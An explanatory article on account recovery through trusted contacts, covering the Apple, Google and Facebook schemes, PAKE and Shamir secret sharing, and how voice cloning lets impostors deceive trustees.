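# Account recovery through trusted people when AI can impersonate them

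## What is account recovery through trusted people, and whom can an attacker impersonate?

Account recovery is how people regain access to an online account or digital wallet after losing what normally opens it, such as a password, phone or hardware key. Some services let owners choose friends or relatives in advance to help. These helpers are called trustees, though Apple and Google call them "recovery contacts" and cryptocurrency wallets call them "guardians". The US standards agency NIST lists trusted contacts as one of four general ways to recover an account in its digital identity guidelines. The other three are a code the owner saved earlier, a code the service sends to an address on file, and a repeat of the identity check from sign-up. NIST expects recovery to be rare, less convenient than an ordinary login and sometimes much slower, and it requires the service to notify the owner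 every time.

### Why services need a fallback, and what it costs

People often lose their credentials. In *It's Not What You Know, But Who You Know*, Schechter, Egelman and Reeder cite a 2004 survey in which 47% of respondents forgot passwords and needed at least one reset a year. They also cite an estimate that passengers lose 60,000 phones a year in New York City's taxis.

Newer technology has made such losses more final. Passkeys, the cryptographic keys starting to replace passwords, are stored on the owner's devices. With end-to-end encryption, a company stores data that only the owner's keys can unlock, so its support staff cannot let anyone back in. Blessing, Anderson and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of login and recovery methods, that 15% of US smartphone owners go online only by phone. A single theft can leave them without any signed-in device. Blessing and colleagues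 call trusted people the only method that works reliably when someone loses all their devices and passwords at once. This is slightly overstated, since a printed recovery code in a relative's safe would survive a fire in the owner's house. But people throw such papers out months later because they have forgotten what they were for.

A fallback is also a second way into an account. An attacker who has one chance in a billion of getting past the login and one in a hundred of getting through recovery will choose recovery, so the strength of the login no longer matters. In 2008 an intruder got into the Yahoo account of Sarah Palin, then a candidate for US vice-president. According to Schechter and colleagues, the recovery question "Where did you meet your spouse?" played a part. The answer was Wasilla High School. A passkey alone does not close this gap. In 2026 Google advised users to keep a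 second login step even if they normally sign in with a passkey, in case someone poses as them and claims to have lost it.

Making recovery very strict doesn't solve the problem either, because an owner who fails a last-resort check has no other way back into the account. Schechter and colleagues chose to give up speed instead. People seldom need recovery, so it can be slow and laborious as long as it works for the owner and fails for everyone else.

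### Alice and her five trustees

Suppose Alice has an account with a service, the company or software that runs the account and decides whether to restore access. While she is still signed in, she names five trustees: her mother, her brother, a colleague, a neighbour and a friend from university. If she is locked out, any three of them can get her back in. The threshold is therefore three of five or, in general, k of n, where n is the number of trustees and k is the number who must help. *On the Security of Trustee-based Social Authentications* (Gong and Wang, 2014) uses almost the same example.

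Alice later loses her phone and finds that she has forgotten her password. She enters her username on the service's recovery page, contacts her trustees and gets help from three of them. She can recover her account even if the other two are unreachable or unwilling to help. An attacker who has fooled two trustees still needs a third. A threshold of one would let an attacker in after fooling any one of the five, while a threshold of five would lock Alice out for good if she couldn't reach one of them.

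### Vouching, approving a new key, returning a share

In the simplest arrangement, each trustee vouches for Alice by telling the service that the person asking is really her. The company could restore her access without them but uses their word as evidence. Google's *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* describes one version. The locked-out owner sees a number on the screen and gives it to the contact, whose own device then shows three numbers, and the contact picks the one that matches. Google still makes the decision, so it can demand more proof and put the account on hold while it notifies the owner. In 2009, Schechter and colleagues built another version for Windows Live ID, then Microsoft's login system. Each trustee fetched a six-character recovery code from the service and gave it to the owner, who needed codes from three of four trustees.

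Many cryptocurrency wallets have no company behind them that could approve a recovery. A program on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, releases the funds to whoever signs with the owner's key. If Alice loses that key, she creates a new one on a new phone and asks her trustees to approve it. Three of them each use their own key to sign a statement that the new key now belongs to the owner. The program counts the signatures and swaps the keys, usually after a fixed waiting period in which an owner who still has the old key can cancel the change. The program checks only the signatures, so a trustee's signature is valid even if they approved an attacker's key believing it was Alice's.

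Approval alone cannot decrypt a file, so for encrypted data the trustees hold pieces of the key, called shares, and return them when Alice needs them. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them restore it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The paper describes n = 2k − 1 as an especially robust choice, and Alice's three-of-five arrangement fits it. She can recover her key even if two shares are lost, and a thief who steals two of the remaining three still learns nothing about it. Apple's *Account recovery contact security* describes a two-part variant in which the recovery contact holds one part and Apple holds the other, and neither can open the data alone.

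Researchers sometimes conflate these kinds of help. *SoK* (2026), a survey of key recovery for cryptocurrency and financial technology, distinguishes rebuilding a lost key from restoring control of an account. But Blessing and colleagues describe Microsoft's codes as pieces of a split key, although each code only showed the service that a trustee vouched for the user, and three codes together decrypted nothing. The difference matters once an impostor has obtained a code or a key share, because a service can cancel a code or let it expire, while a stolen share remains useful as long as enough matching shares exist.

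### The vouchcode of 2006

The idea of building acquaintances into a login system goes back to *Fourth-Factor Authentication* (Brainard, Juels and colleagues, 2006). Security engineers traditionally sort proofs of identity into something you know (a password), something you have (a hardware token) and something you are (a fingerprint). Brainard and colleagues, most of them at the security company RSA, added a fourth, "somebody you know". People had long relied on this informally, as when a system administrator reset the password of a colleague whose voice she recognised on the phone.

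Their problem was an office one. Employees logged in with a PIN and a SecurID token, a key fob or card that displays a fresh number every sixty seconds. Those who left the token at home called the help desk, which cost $15 to $30 a call by the estimates of companies selling alternatives. In the new scheme a colleague does the help desk's job. If Alice is the employee and Harry is her registered helper, it works like this:

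1. Alice phones Harry or walks over to his desk.
2. Harry makes sure that it is her. On the phone he listens for her voice, looks at the caller's number if he can, and asks a question or two if in doubt.
3. Harry logs in to a special web page with his own PIN and token, and enters Alice's name.
4. The server checks that Harry may help Alice and shows him a vouchcode, a short string with about a million possible values.
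5. Harry reads the vouchcode to Alice.
6. Alice enters her username, her PIN and the vouchcode before the session times out, for example after three minutes.
7. She picks a temporary password, which replaces the token for a day or two.
8. The server sends a confirmation to both of them.

Step 6 provides much of the security because Alice still needs her PIN. If an impostor has probability μ of convincing Harry and an independent probability ε of knowing or guessing the PIN, an attack through Harry succeeds with probability με. For example, an impostor with a one in ten chance of fooling Harry and a one in ten thousand chance of knowing or guessing the PIN succeeds, on average, once in a hundred thousand attempts.

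Someone who has forgotten everything has no PIN to enter, so ε drops out and an attacker's chance against a single trustee is μ. Gong and Wang later used nearly the same quantity, which they called spoofing probability: the chance that a trustee approached once by an impostor gives the requested help. Where RSA's scheme relied on a PIN for added protection, Microsoft's last-resort scheme required three codes.

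Brainard and colleagues also distinguished preventing an attack from detecting one. The confirmation in step 8 helps with detection. If Alice receives one on a day when she never called Harry, she knows that somebody has used her name, but by then the intruder already has access. Schechter and colleagues designed an earlier warning. As soon as one trustee requested a code, the service emailed the others and encouraged them to call the owner, who could log in and stop the recovery before the attacker had all three codes.

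### The parts an attacker can play

The attacker's obvious move is to call Alice's brother and pretend to be Alice. Schechter and colleagues regard this as the main threat, along with calls from someone who claims to be acting on Alice's behalf. If the brother believes the caller, the rest of the process looks normal to the service, because a real trustee identifies himself correctly and requests a real code. Politeness also helps the attacker. Brainard and colleagues compare the situation to employees who hold a secure door open for a stranger because challenging the stranger would feel rude.

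The attacker first has to know whom to call, which can be easy to find out. Owners forget whom they chose, so a usable service has to remind them, and anyone who enters the owner's username may get the same reminder. Brainard and colleagues left the list of helpers out of their prototype for this reason. Gong and Wang assume that attackers have the list.

An attacker can also impersonate Alice to the service by entering her username, and her own trustees are the people best placed to succeed. Harry can get a vouchcode without a call from Alice, and then he needs only her PIN. Brainard and colleagues call this the main new risk of their scheme. Blessing and colleagues raise the same concern about Apple accounts with a single recovery contact, since anyone close enough to the owner for that role can probably also answer further questions about them. If recovery requires three trustees, all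 three would have to conspire to do this. *SoK* found that many designs for recovering cryptocurrency keys concentrate on loss and give less detail on malicious helpers.

An attacker can also pose as a trustee, either to the service or to Alice. To deceive the service, the attacker usually takes over the trustee's account. An attacker who already controls the accounts of Alice's mother, neighbour and colleague can approve the recovery without deceiving anyone, and may then be able to use Alice's account to get into the accounts of people who named her as their trustee. The best time to deceive Alice is probably during set-up, when a message from "her brother" with a new email address could lead her to enrol the attacker herself. Brainard and colleagues assumed honest enrolment in their security analysis. During recovery, an attacker posing as a trustee could ask Alice for her PIN or the number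 on her screen.

Finally, the attacker can pose as the service. Alice's brother might receive a fake official message asking him to confirm a request or forward an email. In Microsoft's scheme, anyone with the link in the genuine email to a trustee could retrieve the code, which is why the subject line began with "FOR YOU ONLY". Alice might land on a copy of the recovery page that collects the codes she types in. Schechter and colleagues listed forged sites among the attacks they had yet to study.

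### What the trustee was supposed to recognise

Both early designs relied on trustees to recognise the account owner by voice or appearance. Brainard and colleagues approved requests made by telephone or in person, but wanted email requests discouraged or forbidden because anyone can open an email account in the owner's name. They were adding a menu that required the trustee to state how the owner had made contact, with "E-mail" at the top so that a careless click would lead to a refusal. Schechter and colleagues also told owners to call or visit, though in their own tests, attacks by phone from people close to the owner worked far better than forged email.

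In their 2006 paper, Brainard and colleagues advise against using voices and fingerprints as a main login method, because people expose both in public and others can copy them. Yet a few pages later they rely on Harry knowing Alice's voice, and state that an outsider will fail "with overwhelming probability" to convince him. Presumably they thought a colleague in conversation would be harder to deceive than a machine. That was reasonable at the time, and Blessing and colleagues note that a 2016 recovery scheme still accepted a phone conversation as sufficient identification.

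It is now much harder to assume that a familiar voice is genuine. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) describes cloning software that can work live. In an experiment cited in *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025), listeners mistook a voice clone, synthetic speech modelled on recordings of a particular person, for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Blessing and colleagues sketch the call that a trustee might get: an unfamiliar number, a familiar voice, and a story about a lost smartphone. The story also explains the unfamiliar number, so the caller ID no longer tells Harry much. He was supposed to ask a question or two if in doubt, but he may never doubt a caller who sounds exactly like Alice.

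## How do Apple, Google and Facebook let friends help with recovery?

As of late 2026, Apple and Google both let friends help with recovery. Facebook began testing its own scheme in 2011, launched it in 2013 and announced its end in 2022. In all three, the owner and a trustee share a short code, often over the phone, so the trustee must judge whether the caller is really Alice. The designs differ in where the code starts, how many people must help and what else an impostor needs after fooling them.

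| | Google | Apple | Facebook (withdrawn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the code | Google, on the requester's screen | The contact's device | Facebook, one for each friend |
| Which way it travels | Requester to contact | Contact to requester | Friends to requester |
| How many people must help | One, from up to 10 | One, from up to 5 | Three, from 3 to 5 |
| What else the requester needs | Any further proof Google asks for | Some account details, plus a passcode if the account is in active use | A new email address or phone number, and the name of one trusted friend |

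### Google: picking the right number

Google's scheme is the newest. Liderman and Gronberg (2025) announced it on 15 October 2025 in *6 new ways Google is protecting you from scams*. It is for owners of personal accounts who have forgotten a password, lost the device that holds their passkey or had their account taken over. The usual fallback is a code sent by text message, but Google's *Recovery Contacts* explains that this is hard to use for someone who has lost the phone or never updated the number.

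Alice adds her brother while she is signed in, by entering his email address. Google sends him a request with her name, address and profile photo. He has up to seven days to accept, and another seven days must then pass before he can help her. If he accepts at once, he should be able to help after about a week. Alice can't add anyone while she is locked out or in the middle of a recovery. When her brother accepts, Google emails both her main address and her recovery address.

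These rules hinder a thief who gets a few minutes with Alice's unlocked phone. The thief can name an accomplice as a recovery contact but has to wait a week before the accomplice can help, and Alice may see the email in the meantime.

A Google account can have up to 10 recovery contacts, and one person can serve as a contact for up to 25 accounts, including pending invitations. Children's accounts can't take part. Workspace accounts, which businesses and schools use, can help others but can't have recovery contacts themselves, presumably because an administrator can let people back in. The same restriction applies to accounts in the Advanced Protection Program, Google's strictest security setting, which is meant for people at high risk of targeted attacks. This suggests that Google does not want to rely on a friend's word where a determined impostor is most likely.

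In full, the number matching goes like this:

1. Alice fails to sign in and reaches the recovery page, where she selects her recovery contact or gets a prompt to reach out to them.
2. She taps "Get number", and the page shows a number that expires after 15 minutes.
3. She contacts her brother and tells him the number.
4. His device shows three numbers, and he selects the one she gave him.
5. Google lets her back in or asks for more proof. If it needs more, it puts the account on a temporary security hold and notifies the owner, who can deny the request.

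Having to choose among three numbers makes careless approval less likely. If Google only asked "Is this Alice?", her brother might tap "yes" out of habit. With three numbers, he doesn't know which to pick unless Alice calls him. A blind guess would still be right one time in three, but not having a number should make him stop and think. Matching the number also ties his approval to one attempt. If Alice and an attacker both tried to recover the account on the same evening, he would approve the attempt whose number he had heard.

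None of this helps against a caller with a convincing voice. The attacker enters Alice's email address on the real recovery page and gets a genuine number. They call her brother in her cloned voice, say her phone has been stolen and read him the number. It matches one of his three options, so he selects it. The match shows only that the caller can see Google's recovery page, and the attacker can.

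The match may even reassure him. In its announcement, Google tells owners that a contact "can confirm it's really you by verifying that code". That claim is too strong, because the code is only meaningful if the contact already knows who is calling. Liderman and Gronberg open their post with a warning about voice cloning and deepfakes, yet Google's instructions for recovery contacts include no method for checking the caller. The 15-minute limit doesn't solve this problem. It limits how long a stolen number works, but it also gives an impostor a genuine reason to hurry.

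Google also needs only one contact's help, so each extra contact gives an impostor another person to try. Once a contact confirms the request, the attacker's only remaining obstacles are Google's demand for more proof and the hold that comes with it. Google applies the hold only when the contact's confirmation is not enough, and it does not explain in its instructions when that is. An attacker whose request otherwise looks ordinary might therefore face no delay.

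### Apple: a locked box and its key

Google can open an account whenever it is satisfied with the evidence, but Apple also has to restore data it cannot read. This matters most for people who turn on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to most of what they keep in iCloud, Apple's online storage. Apple (2026) requires them to first set up at least one recovery contact or a recovery key, a long code they store themselves. If those fail, Apple cannot recover the encrypted data.

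Apple lets an account owner name up to five contacts, any one of whom can help alone. Each must be over 13 and have a fairly recent Apple device with a passcode. Most people have to accept an invitation in the Messages app, but Apple adds members of the owner's Family Sharing group automatically. Alice's mother could therefore become a trustee without agreeing to it or thinking about what she would do if someone called.

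During set-up, Alice's phone creates a key that can open her iCloud data. It encrypts this key in a packet, using a second, random key for AES, a standard encryption method. The packet goes to her brother and the AES key goes to Apple, so he can't open it without Apple's help. Apple also creates an authorization secret, which Alice's phone shares with her brother. His devices store the packet and the secret in his iCloud Keychain, where Apple can't read them.

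If Alice is locked out, the two halves come back together as follows:

1. She starts the recovery on a device and confirms some information about her account.
2. She calls or visits her brother.
3. He finds her name in his phone's settings and taps "Get Recovery Code". His phone generates a six-digit code.
4. He tells her the code, and she types it into her device.
5. The two devices use the code to set up an encrypted connection. Apple's servers coordinate the exchange but can't read it.
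6. Once the security checks are complete, his device sends the packet and the authorization secret to hers.
7. Her device presents the secret to Apple, which releases the AES key and authorizes a new password.
8. Her device opens the packet and uses the key inside to decrypt her data.

Steps 6 and 7 show a limit of the split. Alice's brother has both the packet and the secret that helps to release Apple's half. If he turned against her, encryption alone would not stop him, so protecting her data would depend on Apple's checks. Blessing and colleagues give the example of a relative who recovers an account to save the family photos and then realises that it also contains years of messages. If the owner has died, they cannot object.

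Apple has a separate role, the Legacy Contact, for when an account's owner dies. A Legacy Contact must present a death certificate and does not get the passwords in the owner's iCloud Keychain. A recovery contact who pretended to be the dead owner could avoid both restrictions.

Apple doesn't know who an owner's recovery contacts are. It gets some information about a contact only late in a recovery, when that person starts to help, and doesn't keep it. Alice therefore has to remember whom she chose. An attacker can't get the list from Apple either, but could reasonably guess a partner or parent.

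### How six digits can protect a connection

Step 5 looks risky because a six-digit code has only a million possible values. If the two phones used the code directly as an encryption key, anyone who recorded the traffic could try all million codes on their own computer until the data made sense, probably within seconds. Apple could do this too, because its servers carry the traffic.

Apple avoids the problem with password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE). This family of methods lets two devices that know the same short password agree on a long, random key without revealing the password. Hao and van Oorschot's survey, *SoK* (2022), traces PAKE back to a 1992 protocol by Bellovin and Merritt. A sound PAKE must give an eavesdropper nothing to test guesses against and limit an attacker who joins the exchange to one guess per run.

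In ordinary key exchange, which uses no password, both phones start with the same public point P on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together. Multiplying P by a huge number is easy, but there is no known practical way to recover the number from the result. Alice's phone picks a secret random number x and sends xP. Her brother's phone picks y and sends yP. Each phone multiplies what it received by its own secret number, so both get xyP. An eavesdropper who has seen only xP and yP can't work out xyP. But neither phone can verify who is at the other end, so an attacker in the middle could set up one key with Alice and another with her brother.

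Taubert and Wood, in *RFC 9383*, describe SPAKE2+, the PAKE that Apple uses. It closes this gap by hiding each message behind a mask that depends on the code. Both sides turn the code into the same number w, and the protocol provides two more public points, M and N. Slightly simplified, the phones send

X = xP + wM and Y = yP + wN.

Each phone then subtracts the other's mask and multiplies the result by its own secret number:

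x(Y − wN) = xyP and y(X − wM) = xyP.

The phones again have the same result, and they derive the key for their connection from it. If someone guesses the wrong code, they get the wrong number w′ and remove the wrong mask. This leaves a remainder of (w − w′)N, so the two results differ and the confirmation messages the phones exchange at the end don't match.

An eavesdropper can't check guesses against X because x is random, and for every possible code some value of x would have produced the same X. An attacker who takes part in the exchange has to commit to one code and learns only whether it was right. With a six-digit code, each attempt has a one in a million chance of success, so something must also limit the number of attempts. The full protocol adds a second value derived from the password. This value matters mainly when a server stores a record of the password for a long time, because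 a thief who copies the record must still guess the password before posing as the user.

Password-authenticated key exchange (PAKE) was adopted slowly. Cryptography Engineering (2018), a blog post, called PAKE one of the most useful technologies that almost nobody uses and named Apple's iCloud as a rare large exception. In 2022, Hao and van Oorschot also listed Wi-Fi and electronic passports as users of PAKE.

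PAKE protects the code from everyone except the person who hears it. If Alice's brother reads it to an attacker imitating her voice, the attacker's device has the correct w and the calculation works. Apple's *Get a recovery code for a friend or family member* tells contacts to give the code only to the friend or relative directly and to refuse anyone else who asks, but Alice's brother thinks he is following that advice because he hears her voice.

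### What Apple checks besides the code

Apple's contacts are less likely than Google's to approve a request by accident. When someone asks for help by phone, the contact has to open the settings, find the right name and request a code. But anyone who hears the code can pass it on, whereas a Google contact only selects a number that the caller already has. A good voice clone gets past both designs, because both rely on the contact to recognise the caller.

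Apple has added a method that needs no spoken code. If Alice is nearby and both iPhones run the latest version of iOS, her brother gets a prompt asking for his help and holds his phone over an animation on hers. If the scan fails, he can use a code from her device instead. An attacker calling from another country can't do the scan, but contacts can still read out a code over the phone, so the attacker will choose that route. The nearby method would keep out callers with cloned voices only if owners could turn off recovery by spoken code.

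While Alice is still using her account, Apple's stronger protection also requires the requester to provide a recent device passcode or the iCloud Security Code. Apple calls this a "liveness check". It checks for activity on the account, though the term often refers to checking for a living face in front of a camera. The January 2026 edition of Apple's security guide mentions only the security code, but elsewhere it explains that accounts with two-factor authentication use the device passcode to recover stored passwords, so the difference is probably one of wording.

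An impostor who attacks while Alice is using her phone therefore needs the extra passcode, which her brother normally can't supply. If she has lost every device, Apple has no active use to detect and doesn't require the passcode. This is when an honest owner needs recovery, so Apple could not demand the passcode every time. An attacker's best opportunity is when Alice is offline, for example after her only phone has been stolen.

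Blessing and colleagues also note that the requester has to answer additional security questions, and that Apple's documentation suggests a delay between the request and access. Apple tells people who have requested recovery not to use their devices during the delay, since activity would suggest that the request is false. If Alice is still signed in and pays attention, she can notice the attempt. She may also get a notice through another phone number or email address linked to the account.

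### Facebook: three codes from three friends

Of the three companies, only Facebook required help from several people. In October 2011, it began testing a feature called Trusted Friends (Los Angeles Times, *Locked out of Facebook?*, 2011). Account owners chose three to five friends. An owner who was locked out clicked "forgot my password" and asked Facebook to send those friends codes in a Facebook message.

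On 2 May 2013 Facebook launched a revised version as Trusted Contacts. According to The Next Web (2013), owners could choose and change their contacts at any time, instead of only when they had trouble getting in, and the contacts received more information about how to help. The Los Angeles Times' *Give friends keys to your Facebook account with ‘Trusted Contacts’* (2013) reported that Facebook compared the feature to leaving a house key with a friend before a holiday. The comparison understates the protection, because one friend with a house key can get in alone, while Facebook required codes from three friends, as Microsoft's 2009 scheme had.

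The requester entered the email address or phone number on the account, indicated that they no longer had access to it and supplied a new one. They then clicked "Reveal my trusted contacts" and, according to International Business Times, had to type the full name of one of them. This stopped people who knew nothing about Alice, but someone who knew she was close to her brother could get through by typing his name.

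Each friend then had to open a link that Facebook generated in their own security settings, which gave them a code and instructions, according to a company representative in TechNewsWorld's *Facebook’s New Security Feature Puts Friends First*. Alice collected three codes and entered them. Facebook advised owners to choose people they could reach by phone or in person, according to Identity Theft Resource Center's *Keep Your Enemies Close but Your Social Media Friends Closer…*, since someone locked out of Facebook can't send messages there. A call or meeting also let friends hear or see the person asking before they shared a code.

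An owner with only three contacts needed help from all of them, so Facebook recommended choosing more. Either way, an impostor had to persuade three people, whereas Apple and Google now require help from only one.

Bogdan Botezatu, an analyst at the security company Bitdefender, told TechNewsWorld that this was relatively safe, especially if the contacts didn't know each other. Strangers would find it harder to conspire. But contacts who know each other can tell each other about suspicious requests. If Alice's mother mentions a strange call to Alice's brother, that might expose the impostor.

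In 2017 scammers exploited the idea of trusted contacts without attacking the mechanism itself. Blessing and colleagues describe how an attacker who had already taken over one person's account wrote to that person's friends, pretending to need help getting back in. The attacker asked each friend to click a link and send back a recovery code. But the link reset the friend's own password, and the code let the attacker into the friend's account. The scam could work on people who weren't anyone's trusted contacts, as long as they found it plausible that a friend might need a code from them.

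Facebook began notifying users in 2022 that Trusted Contacts would end. The notice on its help page, quoted in Ask Leo!'s *Facebook Trusted Contacts going away*, said the feature "is going away soon" and told users to keep their email address and phone number up to date. WTOP's *Data Doctors* (2022) noted in May that the company had given no reason, and two years later Blessing and colleagues still found no official explanation.

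They suggest that the scam may have contributed to the decision to end the feature. This is possible, but the scam had become known five years earlier. Ending the feature made the scammers' story less believable, but it did not end the password-reset codes they were after. Low use could explain the decision just as well, so the withdrawal is poor evidence that requiring three friends had failed as a security measure.

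### Other platforms in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, kept some role for friends. In December 2022 Instagram announced that locked-out users could ask two friends to confirm their identity. Meta has since emphasized other methods. Its *Account recovery & support* promotes recovery "powered by AI" on both platforms and recognition of devices the owner has used before. In March 2026 Meta began rolling out an AI support assistant in the countries where its Meta AI chatbot is available.

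Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) reports that new account hacks fell by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts rose by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. The recovery figure is relative, so a 30% rise could mean going from 10% to 13% or from 60% to 78%. It also doesn't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes, or show how often impostors get through.

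Friend-assisted recovery is rare even among services that can't decrypt their users' data, whose users most need a fallback. In June 2024 Blessing and colleagues compared 14 widely used encrypted services for storage, email and messaging. Only Apple offered recovery contacts, and only PreVeil, which sells encrypted email and file storage to businesses, offered a recovery group. WhatsApp, Signal, Facebook Messenger and the email provider Proton had neither. Eleven of the 14 offered or required a recovery code that users had to keep safe themselves. Proton, for example, used a 12-word phrase and also let users save a recovery file.

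PreVeil introduced its groups in 2019 because its users have no password. Their devices store the key to their data, so users who lost every device would otherwise lose the data. A locked-out user sees the people they named earlier and chooses which ones to ask for approval. Customers set how many people must approve, and PreVeil describes two of three as typical.

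## How can a key be divided among friends so that some of them can restore it?

The obvious ways to leave an encryption key with friends work badly. If Alice gives each of her five trustees a full copy, any one of them can open her files. If she cuts the key into five pieces, losing one piece locks her out, and four trustees who pool their pieces need to guess only the fifth.

Shamir's 1979 paper begins with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want to use physical locks to secure a cabinet so that it opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Alice's three-of-five arrangement would take ten locks and six keys per trustee. Shamir's solution uses a curve instead of locks.

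### A curve that passes through the key

Two points determine a straight line, and three points determine a parabola. In general, k points with different x-values determine exactly one polynomial of degree k − 1 or less. Alice's phone treats her key as a number D and builds the polynomial

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹,

choosing every coefficient except D at random. The key is the value of the polynomial at x = 0. Trustee number 1 gets q(1), trustee number 2 gets q(2), and so on. Any k of these points determine the polynomial, and therefore the key.

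The phone does all the arithmetic modulo a prime p, keeping only the remainder after dividing by p. The prime must be larger than both D and the number of trustees. Real keys have dozens of digits, but suppose that Alice's key is 8 and p is 17. Her threshold is three, so the phone needs two random coefficients. It draws 4 and 3, which gives q(x) = 8 + 4x + 3x².

| Trustee | x | 8 + 4x + 3x² | Share (remainder modulo 17) |
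|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Brother | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| Colleague | 3 | 47 | 13 |
| Neighbour | 4 | 72 | 4 |
| University friend | 5 | 103 | 1 |

The phone sends out the shares and deletes the polynomial. When Alice later loses the phone, her new one can calculate q(0) directly as a weighted sum of three shares. To find the weight for trustee i, it takes j/(j − i) for each of the other two helpers j and multiplies the results. If her mother, brother and colleague help, the mother's weight is 2/1 × 3/2 = 3. The brother's is −3 and the colleague's is 1, so the phone calculates

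3 × 15 − 3 × 11 + 1 × 13 = 25,

which leaves a remainder of 8. If her colleague, neighbour and university friend help instead, the weights are 10, −15 and 6:

10 × 13 − 15 × 4 + 6 × 1 = 76.

This also leaves 8, because 76 is 4 × 17 + 8. The calculation for some groups produces fractions, but a prime modulus always turns these into whole numbers. For example, 15/8 becomes 4, because 8 × 4 is 32, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by 17.

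Suppose that a thief has stolen the mother's and brother's shares. From the first calculation, the thief knows that the key is 45 − 33 + s = 12 + s modulo 17, where s is the colleague's share. But s is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, and each value gives a different key. The two stolen shares therefore contain no information about the key, so a faster computer wouldn't help. Most cryptographic protocols, by contrast, rely on unproven assumptions about how hard some calculation is, as Tompa and Woll (1988) note in *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters*.

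This depends on using remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, the brother would hold 28, which is D + 2a₁ + 4a₂. That sum is even exactly when D is even, so he could rule out half of all possible keys by himself.

### Replacing the shares

Alice can add a sixth trustee by giving them q(6), without changing anyone else's share. She can also draw a new polynomial for the same key, which gives every trustee a new share. Shamir recommended doing this often, because shares from different polynomials don't combine. If an impostor tricks Alice's brother into giving up his share in March and she replaces all five shares in April, the impostor can't combine the March share with any of the new ones.

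The trustees' devices can change the shares without rebuilding the key. *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, by Chen and Lindell, describes how the devices create random polynomials whose value at zero is 0, send each other shares of these polynomials, and add them to their existing shares. The shares change, but the key, q(0), stays the same. To remove a trustee, the others refresh their shares and leave that person out.

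This lets Alice make the brother's share worthless even if he realises only a day later that he spoke to an impostor, as long as the impostor has not already reached the threshold. However, the remaining trustees must delete their old shares, because any three old shares still produce the key.

### When a trustee returns a false share

Suppose the colleague reports 12 instead of 13. The phone calculates 45 − 33 + 12 = 24, which reduces to 7 and looks as plausible as the real key, 8. Tompa and Woll showed that a cheater can choose the size of the error. If the colleague knows which other trustees are taking part, he can work out that his share has a weight of 1, so lowering it by one lowers the result by one. If he then sees the result, he can add one and have the real key while everyone else has a false one. In Alice's case, only her phone should receive the result, so the more likely harm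 is that she stays locked out.

Tompa and Woll's remedy is a small change to the scheme. Each trustee gets a random, secret x-value instead of a number from 1 to 5, so a cheater can't calculate the weights. They also use a prime far larger than the largest possible key. A false share then almost always produces a number too large to be a key, which exposes the cheating.

Cryptocurrency wallets have an easier check. Every private key has a matching public key, so the owner's device can test whether the rebuilt key matches it. Both recovery schemes in *KeyClub and RandRec* (2024), by the research team at the blockchain company Supra, use this test. If it fails, Alice knows that the key is wrong but not whose share caused the error. If all five trustees answer and only one share is false, she can find it because the other four points lie on one parabola. If only three answer, she has no extra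 points to compare.

Verifiable secret sharing tests each share separately. In *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Feldman (1987) wanted shares that trustees could check without talking to one another, partly because the person handing them out might also cheat or make a mistake. Chen and Lindell give the elliptic-curve version, which uses the same one-way multiplication as Apple's six-digit code, with a public point called G.

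Besides sending the shares, Alice's phone publishes D, a₁ and a₂ in disguise, as the points C₀ = D·G, C₁ = a₁·G and C₂ = a₂·G. The colleague is trustee number 3 and has share s, so he checks whether

s·G = C₀ + 3C₁ + 9C₂.

In the small example the right side is (8 + 12 + 27)·G = 47·G. The curve must have exactly 17 such points to match the prime, so 47·G equals 13·G. The share 13 passes and 12 fails. Alice's new phone can run the same test on every returned share to find whose is wrong.

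Once D·G is published, anyone can test a guess at D against it. This is harmless if D is a long random private key, since D·G is then the public key, but it would be dangerous if D were a short password. In *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Pedersen removed this weakness with a scheme that lets trustees check their shares but reveals nothing at all about the secret to fewer than k of them.

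### The person asking for the share

Fewer than k shares reveal nothing about the key, and verification shows whether each share is genuine, but Alice's brother can't use these guarantees to determine whether the woman on the phone is Alice. If three trustees each give a genuine share to an impostor, every check passes and the calculation returns the right key. Verification even helps the impostor slightly, because a suspicious trustee can no longer get rid of a caller by making up a share.

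Shamir gives the example of a company that needs three executives to sign a cheque, so that a dishonest executive must find two accomplices. The other two executives don't have to be willing or even know about the fraud, because the proof depends only on how many shares the attacker has, however the attacker got them.

Later designs usually assume that the identity problem is already solved. *KeyClub and RandRec* assumes that the owner and guardians communicate over secure, authenticated channels such as TLS, the encryption web browsers use for secure sites. TLS normally proves the identity of a website. It can identify a person only if that person still has a key or certificate, and someone trying to recover an account may have neither.

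In Xuan's (2020) *An End-to-End Encryption Solution for Enterprise Content Applications*, an employee hands out shares only to colleagues she can see, over Bluetooth or another short-range connection. This prevents an attacker from enrolling fake trustees remotely. To get the shares back, she visits these colleagues, whose devices check her company-issued public key, so the scheme works if she has forgotten a password but still has that credential. Xuan also proposed a version in which colleagues would surrender shares to law enforcement, and stated that it works only if attackers can't trick the colleagues into handing them over.

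### Apollo: hiding the trustees among all contacts

Another approach is to hide from the attacker whom to deceive. In *Towards Self-Recovery and Metadata Privacy in Social Vault Recovery with Apollo*, Mishra, Colombo and colleagues (2025) present Apollo, a prototype that sends data to everyone in the user's address book. Trustees get real shares, while other contacts get chaff, random data that looks the same. Contacts can't tell which kind they have, or whether the user has anything to recover, because phones would also exchange chaff for people with no vault. Mishra and colleagues want Apollo to be part of the phone's operating system, because installing a separate app would suggest that the user had something to protect.

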